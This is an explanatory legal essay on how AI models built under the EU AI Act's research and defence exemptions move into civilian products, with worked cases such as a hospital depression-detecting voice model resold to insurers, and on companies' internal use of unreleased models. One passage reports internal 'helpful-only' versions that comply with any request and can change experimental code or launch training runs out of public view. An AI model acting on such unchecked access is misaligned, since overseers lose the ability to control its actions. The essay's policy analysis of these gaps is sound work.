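# How AI built under research and defence exemptions reaches civilian markets

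## What scope exemptions are and how a system leaves one

Most laws on artificial intelligence entirely exclude some systems, purposes or organisations, usually those in scientific research, defence and national security. A clause that does this is called a scope exemption, and none of the law's duties apply to what it covers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has exemptions for all three fields. Models and datasets from those fields still end up in ordinary products, since a trained model is a file and files are easy to copy. The safety duties on such a product then depend on how and when the model or dataset left exempt work, and who holds it now.

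### A voice model leaves the hospital

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, illustrates the problem with an invented case. Patients volunteer their anonymised records and audio recordings to a clinical research group at a public university hospital, which uses them to train a model that can detect depression or an anxiety disorder from speech. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers a model learns from its data. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy or modify the model.

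The hospital might then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. Or it might share the anonymised recordings, which the insurer uses to train its own model. If the voice model is one part of a larger risk calculation, the predicted illness can affect an applicant's score without anyone producing, storing or reading a diagnosis. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add a variant in which the new owner builds software for judging job interviews.

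The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does little to stop the transfer, because it covers only personal data, and the scenario assumes that both the recordings and the weights are anonymous. Voices are hard to anonymise, though, and if the recordings still identify patients, the GDPR applies to sharing them. It applies in any case once the insurer scores a particular applicant, but the insurer can ask for consent, and an applicant who refuses may get no policy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to a precedent for the data route in UK Biobank, a British store of volunteers' health data that shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

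Under the AI Act the hospital's model starts outside the law, because the group built it and uses it solely for scientific research. An exit is the event after which an exemption no longer covers a system. Who owes what after the exit depends on a handful of definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online edition of that part of the Act:

- A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name.
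- A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority in a professional capacity.
- Placing on the market means first making a system or model available in the EU, for payment or free.
- Putting into service means the first use of a system for its intended purpose, including use by its own developer.
- The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents.

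An insurer that builds the voice model into its own scoring software and runs it on callers is both provider and deployer. Its software is also a high-risk system, because the Act lists pricing life and health insurance as a high-risk use, along with screening job applicants. High-risk systems need risk management, documented data, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks before sale or use that the system meets the law's requirements. A recruiter may face a stricter rule, because the Act bans tools that infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and a depression score taken from a voice comes close to inferring emotion.

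Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that no effective legal limits exist on reusing trained models, even under the AI Act, which was not yet final when they wrote. The notice for a talk they gave in June 2025, Oxford Internet Institute's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), still describes such reuse as outside both the GDPR and the Act. They are right about the transfer of a model but overstate the lack of limits on its use. Only AI systems and general-purpose AI models can be placed on the market in the Act's sense. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and the EU regulates them separately from the systems built on them. A model that only detects depression is not general-purpose, and a file of weights alone is arguably not yet a system. The hospital can therefore plausibly hand over the file without triggering any duty under the Act. The insurer would find the Act's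 duties harder to avoid, because its scoring software is a system with a high-risk purpose, wherever the parts came from.

The high-risk duties for uses such as insurance and recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas affected. An insurer that starts scoring callers in December 2026 has about a year before those duties apply to it.

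Leakage occurs when the voice model reaches insurance applicants without meeting the safety duties that would have applied to a civilian-built equivalent. The term also covers datasets and techniques, but not every transfer. If, in 2028, the insurer documents the hospital's data, completes the conformity assessment and puts a trained person in charge of the scores, the transfer is lawful and fully compliant. No rule covers the hospital's handover of the bare weights. A recruiter who secretly runs the model on recorded interviews breaks the GDPR, but probably nobody will find out. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that such violations are hard to prove, often do little damage in a single case and rarely reach a court. The difference matters for reform because a new law could cover the hospital's handover, while the recruiter is already breaking an existing one.

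### Why legislators exempt research and defence

The stated reason for exempting research is academic freedom. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, bases the exemption on respect for freedom of science, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The other reason is the public's low exposure to systems still being researched, which is reflected in where the exemption ends. The Act does not apply to work on a system until somebody places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* confirms. This means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which is when people outside the project start to encounter it. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*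 (2026), lets more developers run such tests under safeguards, including developers of high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act does not define research. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, worry that an organisation could run a harmful system on real people, for example to choose whom to investigate, and call it research because it only wanted to see the results. The people affected would have no way of knowing this.

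The legal argument for the defence and national security exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's drafters added that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the treaties required so broad a clause. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's national security clause does not make EU law inapplicable. If they are right, the exemption was a political choice, and a later legislature could narrow it.

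Exempt work may still be subject to other laws. The Dutch intelligence services, for example, operate under a 2017 statute that sets requirements for data quality and the reliability of algorithmic models. But the case for national control is weak once a police force or a retailer is using the army's software. The Act's drafters accepted this and included military systems that someone uses for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

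### What moves, and by which exits

Weights are the easiest thing to trace because they are stored in a file, often with a name attached. Their developer can sell them privately or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Some developers publish under a research-only licence, which allows a model or dataset to be used for research but not commercially. A developer may be able to sue someone who breaks these terms, but the licence can't prevent copying.

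Data is harder to trace. An insurer that trains its own model on the hospital's recordings produces new weights, and the finished product may not show where the recordings came from. Techniques are harder still to trace, because they move with the people who know them. A researcher who leaves the hospital for a start-up knows which features of speech worked and which didn't, and can use that knowledge there without transferring any files. The AI Act regulates systems and models, so it doesn't cover that knowledge, and the start-up's product has to comply in its own right.

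A system most clearly leaves an exemption when it is sold, because the Act treats the sale of a system or a general-purpose model as placing it on the market. Free release can also count, but only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, so it is debatable whether a university that simply posts its work online has placed it on the market. Systems under free and open-source licences have a separate exemption, which does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

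A real case of free release closely resembles the voice scenario. Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California, spent $30 million on software that listens for depression and anxiety. AI Directory reported that in February 2026 the company announced it was closing, after failing to get timely clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. In its farewell letter, Kintsugi promised to open its voice models, methods and years of research to everyone. Kintsugi was a commercial developer, not an exempt research group, so the release was not an exit from a research exemption. Still, the models are much like what the insurer in the scenario would want. In a slide deck for the FDA, Kintsugi described a language-agnostic product that needs 20 seconds of speech and runs in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". Anyone who downloads the model can ignore the narrower limits in its accompanying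 notes, where Kintsugi restricts it to a single voice speaking English, warns that noise may degrade the results, and gives research, clinical decision support and monitoring as the intended uses.

First operational use does not require a buyer. If the hospital's doctors begin using the voice model to decide whom to refer to a psychiatrist, the hospital has put its own research project into service and becomes the provider. A change of purpose can be even harder to notice, because the weights can stay on the same server under the same name when somebody first uses the output to make a decision about a person. There is no invoice to date the change, so the parties may later disagree about when it happened.

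Moving a system into a spin-off company often does not bring it under the Act's duties right away. When the research group founds a firm to sell voice screening, the purpose is no longer solely scientific, so the research exemption no longer applies. But the Act also exempts product development before a system reaches the market. The firm can keep training and refining the model, possibly for years, until the duties begin with the first supply or the first real use.

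### Rules that attach to a purpose and rules that attach to a thing

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose. Medical-device rules largely work the same way, based on what the manufacturer says the device is for. Such rules start to apply when a system is put to a use they cover, regardless of where it came from. A hiring tool built on a hospital's research model is therefore subject to the same duties as any other hiring tool.

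The drawback of purpose-based rules is that they don't require anyone to keep records for a purpose nobody has chosen yet. After the switch, the new provider may therefore need facts about the training data that the hospital never recorded. The rules also rely heavily on the provider's own account of the product. The July 2026 amendment increased that reliance by redefining a safety component, one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. According to the European Union, an AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property.

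Export controls apply to specific items. The EU keeps a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and updates it each year, as EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)27* (2024) describes. A company needs authorisation to export a listed item even if its customer plans only civilian uses. Member states can add controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights.

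Funding conditions similarly bind whoever takes the grant, and they govern the work it pays for. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, began with a rule that its ordinary projects focus exclusively on civil applications. In a text amending several funding programmes, the European Parliament (2025) allowed for defence research and development as well. A company that later buys the results with its own money may have no obligations to the funder.

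An item-based rule has the major advantage that it still applies when the item's use changes. But such rules usually have a different purpose. The EU controls exports to prevent the misuse of civilian technology for military purposes or repression abroad, so an export licence for the voice model would not be evidence that the model works on job applicants.

Some laws combine both designs. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models attach to the model regardless of its use, but they start only when someone places it on the market. The GDPR protects personal data and ties that data to the purpose of its collection. Anonymisation ends both protections. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier started from this gap and proposed a purpose limit that would stay attached to the model, but their proposal is not law.

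### Questions to put to any system

Four questions sort out most cases, and they work best in this order.

1. Which exemption covered it? The answer should name a clause in a particular law, because exemptions do not carry over. The hospital's model was outside the AI Act while the GDPR still applied to any recordings that identified patients. If no clause ever covered the system, there was no exit, and the duties applied all along.

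2. What ended the exemption, and on what date? Look for a sale, a release, a first use on real people or a new purpose. The date matters because the law changes: an insurer that began scoring callers in December 2026 and one that begins in January 2028 face different duties.

3. Who is responsible now? Under the AI Act this is usually whoever put their name on the system that people now encounter, and often not the group that trained the model. Where only bare weights or data have moved, the answer may be nobody yet.

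4. What evidence is missing? Ask where the data came from, what the people in it agreed to, and on whom anyone has tested the model. The hospital's patients volunteered for psychiatric research and spoke to clinicians. The insurer's callers are a different population on a worse line, and unless someone has tested the model on them, its error rate there is unknown.

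## Checking a claim to the EU research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two research exemptions, and a claim that fails under one may succeed under the other. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI*, call them the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption. The scientific-use exemption, in Article 2(6), covers finished systems used only for science. The development-phase exemption, in Article 2(8), covers work on a system before it reaches the market or is first put to real use. A mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendment changed neither paragraph, so earlier commentary still fits the current wording.

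Neither paragraph requires anyone to register a claim or ask permission. An organisation decides for itself that it is exempt, and whoever later takes over its model has to work out whether the exemption applied.

### What the two paragraphs require

Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that somebody "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". The purpose has to be scientific both when the team builds the system and when somebody first uses it. "Sole" rules out mixed use, so a tumour classifier used in both a study and patient care doesn't qualify. The exclusion also covers the system's output, so researchers can analyse and publish its predictions freely. It presumably doesn't cover a doctor who uses a prediction to treat a patient, because the system then has a second purpose.

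The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions only putting a system into service, which covers a developer's own use and direct supply to a deployer. The defence exemption in Article 2(3) also lists placing on the market and use. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) conclude that the research exemption covers in-house research and direct supply to a research partner, but perhaps not publication. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis go further and treat a system marketed solely for research as exempt. The wording supports Wernick and Meding's reading, because the contrast with Article 2(3) is otherwise hard to explain, but a court might give more weight to the Act's stated respect for freedom of science.

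Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not depend on the activity's purpose. Recital 25, as reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, expressly includes product-oriented research, such as a company's work on a diagnostic tool that it plans to sell. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes Article 2(8) as covering systems developed solely for research and development, which makes the exemption sound narrower than it is. Exempt work must still comply with other EU law, such as the GDPR, and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

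The two exemptions overlap while a university team is training a purely scientific model. Nobody needs to establish the team's purpose at that stage, because Article 2(8) applies whatever the team hopes to do with the result. Purpose matters from the day of first use, when Article 2(8) stops applying and only Article 2(6) can keep the system outside the Act.

The Act's definition of general-purpose models leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Wernick and Meding think this carve-out, rather than Article 2(6) or 2(8), probably governs general-purpose models. The carve-out may be incomplete, however. According to Lexis+, a legal research service, the Commission has acknowledged in a question-and-answer paper that some duties of general-purpose model providers relate to the development stage, despite Article 2(8). A developer of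 such a model therefore can't assume that it has no duties before release, especially if its own staff already use the model at work.

### Purpose at development, then purpose at use

For a system already in use, the check begins with what its developers intended. The best evidence is documents from the time of development, such as the grant application, the ethics protocol, the agreement with any partner, a patent filing or a business plan. Meszaros and colleagues say that an organisation's public or private status is only an indication, and that the deciding factor is whether it carried out the activity exclusively for scientific research. They acknowledge that original intent can be difficult to prove. EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research, and the research provisions in the GDPR and the Copyright Directive also leave the term loosely defined.

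A company's involvement in a project probably does not rule out the exemption. Some funders require a company partner from the start, even for projects with no foreseeable application, and others oblige researchers to share their findings with industry. Wernick and Meding report that commentators accept that even work at a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes count as scientific research. A contract that gives the company the right to sell the particular system is much stronger evidence against a sole scientific purpose than its involvement alone.

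A system's purpose is easier to establish once it is in use. The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and an outsider can often observe what people do with the output. If doctors see the score during a consultation, the hospital is not using the system only for research, even if the protocol describes it as research.

The two answers can combine in four ways, which Meszaros and colleagues assess as follows.

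| Purpose at development | Purpose at first use | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|
| Only scientific research | Only scientific research | Yes |
| Only scientific research | Not only scientific research | No |
| Not only scientific research | Only scientific research | Unclear |
| Not only scientific research | Not only scientific research | No |

A system that a university builds to analyse cancer images, and uses in the laboratory without diagnosing anyone, belongs in the top row. If a hospital then adopts it for routine care, the system moves to the second row and loses the exemption.

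Meszaros and colleagues illustrate the unclear combination with a team that sets out to build a melanoma detector for patients but decides halfway through to finish and use it only for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the system, because part of its development had a clinical aim. They find that result illogical. The wording leaves open whether research must be the sole purpose throughout development or only of the finished system. The phrase "specifically developed" gives the team some support, since it ended up developing the system specifically for research.

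They are firm about another case in the same row, in which a university buys a company's system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. They say the university can't claim the exemption, because the company did not develop the system solely for science. Recital 25 supports them by stating that any other AI system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act, though recitals guide interpretation and don't bind. The melanoma detector seems to differ because nobody ever marketed it, whereas the company's tool was already on the market, and so within the Act, before the university bought it. That is a reason for leniency towards the melanoma team, although Article 2(6) doesn't draw the distinction.

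In the unclear case, few duties would follow even if the exemption failed, because high-risk status depends largely on intended purpose and a melanoma system whose only stated purpose is research is unlikely to be high-risk. The university that bought its tool is a deployer, and most compliance work falls on the vendor. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, do not apply until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The exemption matters far more when a team uses a system with a listed high-risk purpose on real people, for example to rank actual job applicants in an experiment.

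A project can also move from research to commercial use. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model built purely for research loses its exemption retroactively once it turns out to be commercially valuable, or whether it can never leave research at all. Recital 25 largely answers this. Anyone who markets a system, or puts it into service, as a result of research must still comply with the AI Act. That obligation doesn't retroactively make the research unlawful, and it doesn't forbid the sale.

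Bizzaro and Napolitano also worry that somebody might have to check a trained model for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. The Act doesn't require the research to have complied at the time, but the seller of a high-risk system now needs records that may not exist.

### Where the laboratory ends

The last step is to check whether the system reached anyone outside the laboratory before its official launch, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act.

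Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 60 or takes place in a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that an authority supervises. A developer who ignores the conditions loses this protection, and the test may then count as putting the system into service, which would make the provider duties in force at the time apply.

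Article 60 applies to high-risk systems. The developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and wait for approval. If the authority doesn't reply within thirty days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The developer must also register the test, which can last six months, or up to twelve if the developer gives notice and explains why. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without a reason. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system recommends. The Act's bans still apply.

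The procedure used to cover only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date of the procedure's extension to regulated products. Member states can choose whether to set up their own testing frameworks for a further group of products that includes cars and aircraft.

These conditions help anyone checking a system's history, because a lawful test leaves behind a submitted plan, a registration number and dated consent forms. If a developer says it tested a high-risk system on the public but can produce none of these records, the test was probably unlawful.

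All of this depends on knowing when conditions are "real-world", a phrase the Act repeats in its definition of the testing but never defines. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the meaning has to be inferred from the testing procedure, which fits more than one reading. Conditions could count as real-world because of where the system runs, because its data is live, or because it can affect people.

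If the research group tests the hospital voice model on last year's recordings, using a server in its own laboratory, that is development on almost any view. If the group instead connects the model to the clinic's telephone line and only the researchers see the scores, the model uses live data from outside the laboratory but changes no patient's care. Bizzaro and Napolitano would end the exemption once somebody uses a system in a real environment with real data, which probably covers the telephone test. The rule that recommendations must be reversible suggests the exemption still applies, since there is nothing to reverse unless somebody might act on a recommendation.

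Meszaros and colleagues give most weight to intended purpose. On their reading, a diagnostic system running in a hospital may well be undergoing real-world testing even if the staff never see its output, while a check of its hardware or data connection probably isn't such a test. This reading follows the definition more closely than a rule about live data would. The difference matters considerably to patients because it determines whether anyone asks for their consent and whether an authority hears about the project.

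Real-world testing does not seem to end the exemption for a purely scientific system. The sentence that excludes such testing is in Article 2(8) and refers only to "that exclusion", and Article 2(6) has no equivalent. The Act also defines this testing as a way to check conformity with the Act, which a system that will never leave research does not need to demonstrate. On this wording, a psychologist could study how volunteers respond to a persuasive chatbot in their own homes and rely on Article 2(6) alone. Recital 25 still calls for recognised ethical and professional standards, but the Act's own consent and approval rules would not apply.

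That leaves room for the mislabelled experiments that Constantino and van der Linden fear. The best protection in the text is the requirement that science be the sole purpose. Once an organisation uses the output to decide whom to investigate, it has a second purpose, and the exemption no longer applies, even if the study is sincere.

Providers might also try to collect real-world data while claiming to be in development. Meszaros and colleagues describe hypothetical cases of testing abroad, mixing live data into a simulation, and declaring only part of a system. They expect such schemes to fail and probably to break the law, because the Act applies to providers in other countries when the output is used in the EU. This protects people in the EU, but if the test subjects and the results both stay elsewhere, the Act offers little basis for intervening, at least until the finished system enters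 the European market.

### Too loose or too narrow

The legal scholar Liane Colonna asks in the title of a 2023 book chapter whether the research exemption is "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to use gaps or ambiguities in a law to avoid its stricter requirements. Colonna wrote before the Act was final, but the concern has persisted. Meszaros and colleagues worry that a company could develop a model under the guise of science and later turn it into a product, avoiding the early costs of compliance.

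Under the final text, a company gains very little by labelling commercial development as scientific research, because Article 2(8) already exempts openly commercial development. When the company sells the product, the duties apply whatever it called the project. It may save money by not keeping records during development, but it could do that without the research label, and it risks having to reconstruct them later. Wernick and Meding, drawing on Colonna, note that in practice providers have to start planning for compliance during research and development.

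An organisation that already relies on a system's output can avoid both the high-risk duties and the Article 60 procedure by calling the whole exercise research. The fear of arbitrage is well founded for these systems. They are also the hardest to detect, because the organisation never has to tell anyone that it is claiming an exemption.

Wernick and Meding make the opposite complaint, that the exemptions don't adequately protect ordinary academics who publish their work. Machine learning researchers routinely upload code and models to platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face with their papers, and the main conferences encourage it. Article 2(6) does not mention publication, a free download can still count as commercial supply, and the open-source exemption doesn't help with high-risk systems. A university group that publishes a working system for marking exams could therefore become a provider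 and have to manage risks and keep documentation over the system's lifetime. Universities can be fined up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk rules.

Much depends on whether a university's upload is commercial. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, calls for a case-by-case judgement based on the regularity of the supplies, the kind of product and producer, and the supplier's intentions. Supplies by non-profit organisations can be commercial, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are not. Wernick and Meding argue that the concept is broad enough to include professional activity in general, citing the Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use. But that exemption is part of the definition of a deployer, so it is weak evidence of when supply is commercial. A doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper seems closer to the occasional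 supplier, while a laboratory that maintains a series of releases with a corporate sponsor is much more likely to be considered commercial.

The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems, not to models on their own, so researchers can reduce their risk of incurring those duties by publishing only the model. Wernick and Meding advise them to do this, to state that the model is for scientific research and not for high-risk purposes, and to restrict access to research use. They also advise requiring anyone who downloads the model to agree that any other use changes its purpose and may make them the provider. They admit that nobody knows how much protection such terms give. The terms also work poorly for general-purpose models, and they do not excuse a developer who intended the model as a product.

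This advice has a drawback that they don't discuss. A licence that permits only research is not an open-source licence in the usual sense, so a researcher who adopts one probably gives up the separate exemption for open-source systems. The licence also does nothing to protect the people on whom somebody later uses the model.

The research exemptions appear to cover prohibited practices, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) provide that the regulation "does not apply", and the bans are part of the regulation. Legislators expressly kept the bans in force in the open-source exemption, which leaves out systems that fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices, but they put no such exception in the research exemptions. Wernick and Meding therefore go too far when they say that the research exemptions do not cover prohibited practices, so that even in-house research on a banned type of system could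 create liability.

Bizzaro and Napolitano compare the exemptions with the GDPR's provisions for research, which in their view created paperwork instead of freedom, especially for small institutions. They predict a similar drift towards "compliance-driven research". They also conclude that the exemptions lack clarity, citing Michèle Finck's 2025 editorial in *GRUR International*, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. Kostov (2026) observes that even a full exclusion of scientific research can appear insufficient if it covers only research for the "sole purpose" of science and separates that from product-oriented work.

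The objection that the Act burdens research is strongest when a system is released. It is weak for laboratory work, because Article 2(8) requires no approval or documentation there, even if the work is product-oriented. Bizzaro and Napolitano blame approval processes and documentation for delaying research, but under the Act those burdens arise mainly from real-world tests and from systems in use. Meszaros and colleagues offer a more convincing example, in which a research group gives a disease-prediction model to public bodies or charities for free. If that counts as real-world use, the group may face the same duties as a company, and Meszaros and colleagues warn that commercial suppliers from outside the EU could take its place.

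The exemptions are broad before release, and hardly anyone is checking at that stage. It is unclear how they apply at release, when an honest researcher most needs to know. Tightening the definition of research would do little for academics who want to publish. A clear rule on non-commercial publication would help them, but it would also make it easier for research models to reach products without documentation unless it set requirements for the next user.

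### What the Commission has said

The European Commission discussed research briefly in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, and interpreted the exemptions more generously than Wernick and Meding do. Under the guidelines, developers may experiment before release with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product, and scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the guidelines as legal explanations with practical examples. They do not bind the courts, but a laboratory that studies manipulation can cite them if a regulator objects.

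The Commission has been slow to issue fuller guidance. In December 2025 it announced that several sets of guidelines would follow during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*). Its notice of 30 January 2026, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, lists planned guidance on high-risk classification, transparency and incident reporting. The notice also says that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products, but it gives no date for providing it.

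As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidance on Article 2(6) or 2(8). Meszaros and colleagues want the guidance to include criteria for what qualifies as research, a definition of real-world conditions and a way to decide when a system has moved from research into use. Until then, an organisation that relies on either exemption would do well to keep a dated record of its reasons for doing so, written while the people who know the project's purpose are still available.

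## Unreleased models that AI companies use themselves

An AI company can use a new model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary. A company can also choose never to release its strongest model. In either case, the company may call its internal use research while the model writes code for its products, helps train the models it sells or produces results that it publishes.

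Internal versions can be riskier than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders rarely learn of this, and when employees start using a model, there is no public record that it has moved beyond research.

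### How internal use can bring a model under the AI Act

The AI Act has no article on internal use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in its memorandum *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) that the Act still covers most of it.

The argument starts from the definition of putting into service, which includes a provider's own use. Suppose a company builds a coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision, for its engineers in the EU. Their use is the agent's intended purpose, so the company puts it into service when they first use it for real work. The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover that use, because it applies only to work on the system itself. It covers an engineer who adjusts the agent's training, but not a colleague who has the finished agent write billing software.

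The Act can apply to companies outside the EU in two other ways. Their staff in the EU may count as deployers, even if the company built the agent elsewhere. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output somebody uses in the EU, for example when a company runs an agent abroad and sends the resulting research to its European office.

A coding agent is not normally high-risk, so putting one into service triggers few duties. The heavier duties fall on the provider of the general-purpose model inside it, who must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across society. But those duties begin only when the provider places the model on the market, and the Act doesn't mention putting a model, as opposed to a system, into service.

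Apollo uses Recital 97 to close this gap. Under the recital, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically be a system, because it usually has some form of interface. On this reading, a bare model that researchers query in an experiment can stay outside the Act, but it is legally on the market once the company builds it into an agent for daily work, even if no customer has seen it.

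The remaining exemption, for scientific use under Article 2(6), applies only if science is the sole purpose of both development and use. To define "scientific", Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, or a small model built to make its internal workings easier to understand. It would not cover work on using chips more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, would presumably not qualify either, because it made the company's data centres and model training more efficient.

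The analogy is useful for judging purpose but weak for judging scale. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. The GDPR's concept of research is also broader and includes technological development and privately funded work.

### The case against coverage

The strongest contrary reading also relies on Recital 97. After the sentence about integration, the recital adds that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception applies even if the model is part of a system in service.

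The exception for research and development in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports this reading. A company can therefore argue that legislators chose market entry as the starting point and that a recital can't change that. Kwon and Casper describe this as an assumption inherited from product law, which treats development as the first stage and use outside the company as the source of risk.

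Apollo Research has a reasonable answer for work that feeds into products, because the recital's exception has conditions. The result under those conditions depends on how the unreleased model is used.

| Internal use | Does the exception for internal processes apply? |
|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | Probably, if nobody uses the summaries to judge employees |
| Writing code for a product already on sale | Doubtful, especially if the product depends on that code |
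| Helping to train a model the company will sell | Unclear, because the work is part of building the product but perhaps not of providing it |
| Ranking job applicants | No, because it affects their rights, and the system is also high-risk |

Pistillo's second answer is that excluding internal general-purpose models would produce an odd result, because the Act would apply to a company's weaker, specialised systems but not to its most capable models. This is a good policy argument but a weaker legal one, since legislators gave general-purpose models a lighter set of duties. Pistillo also suggests that internal business use might itself count as "placing on the market", and cites Commission guidelines that list a model "used for internal processes" as an example. He concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between it and "putting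 into service".

Apollo's case is therefore strong for systems and less certain for the models inside them. The Commission could clarify the following points in guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle them with binding effect:

- Whether a process is "essential for providing a product" if the company needs it to build the product but not to run it.
- Where science ends when the subject is AI itself. A new training method may begin as basic research and end up in the next commercial model.
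- When use begins, since training and use can overlap. Anthropic's staff worked with several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training.
- Whether Article 2(6) can exempt a system built solely for science if the general-purpose model inside it was not.
- How much has to happen "in the Union" when a company runs a model in California and employees in Dublin use the results.

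### Publishing what an unreleased model produces

Article 2(6) exempts scientific systems and models "including their output". A recent case raises the question of how much those words cover. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. It had started training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems during its evaluation, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

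Producing mathematics, which is plainly science, doesn't make the model exempt. The exemption covers a model's output only if the model itself was made and used solely for science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was working to release the model responsibly and that such evaluations speed up the development of tools for scientists. A general model being prepared for release to customers also has a commercial purpose.

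Article 2(8) is a better fit. Giving a new model hard problems to solve is testing, and publishing the answers doesn't by itself put the model into service. This would change if OpenAI kept the model running mainly to produce mathematics, because that would look like use for an intended purpose. Even then the practical effect would be small. A theorem is neither an AI system nor a model, so the Act places no duties on a mathematician who builds on it or a company that uses it in software.

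The words "including their output" are most plausibly meant to prevent a conflict with the rule on foreign systems. Without them, a purely scientific system in Boston might come under the Act because a laboratory in Berlin used its results. The words are unlikely to exempt a company that runs a "scientific" model and feeds its answers into a hiring service, because the model then has a second purpose.

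Mathematicians have raised a separate objection that the AI Act doesn't address. In September, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, which it said "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI consulted the group and published computing estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it defended continued testing of its internal models.

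### Distillation into a product

In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the student learns to reproduce the answers. The student can be much smaller and cheaper to run, yet it acquires part of the teacher's ability and possibly some of its faults. Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that it had not released.

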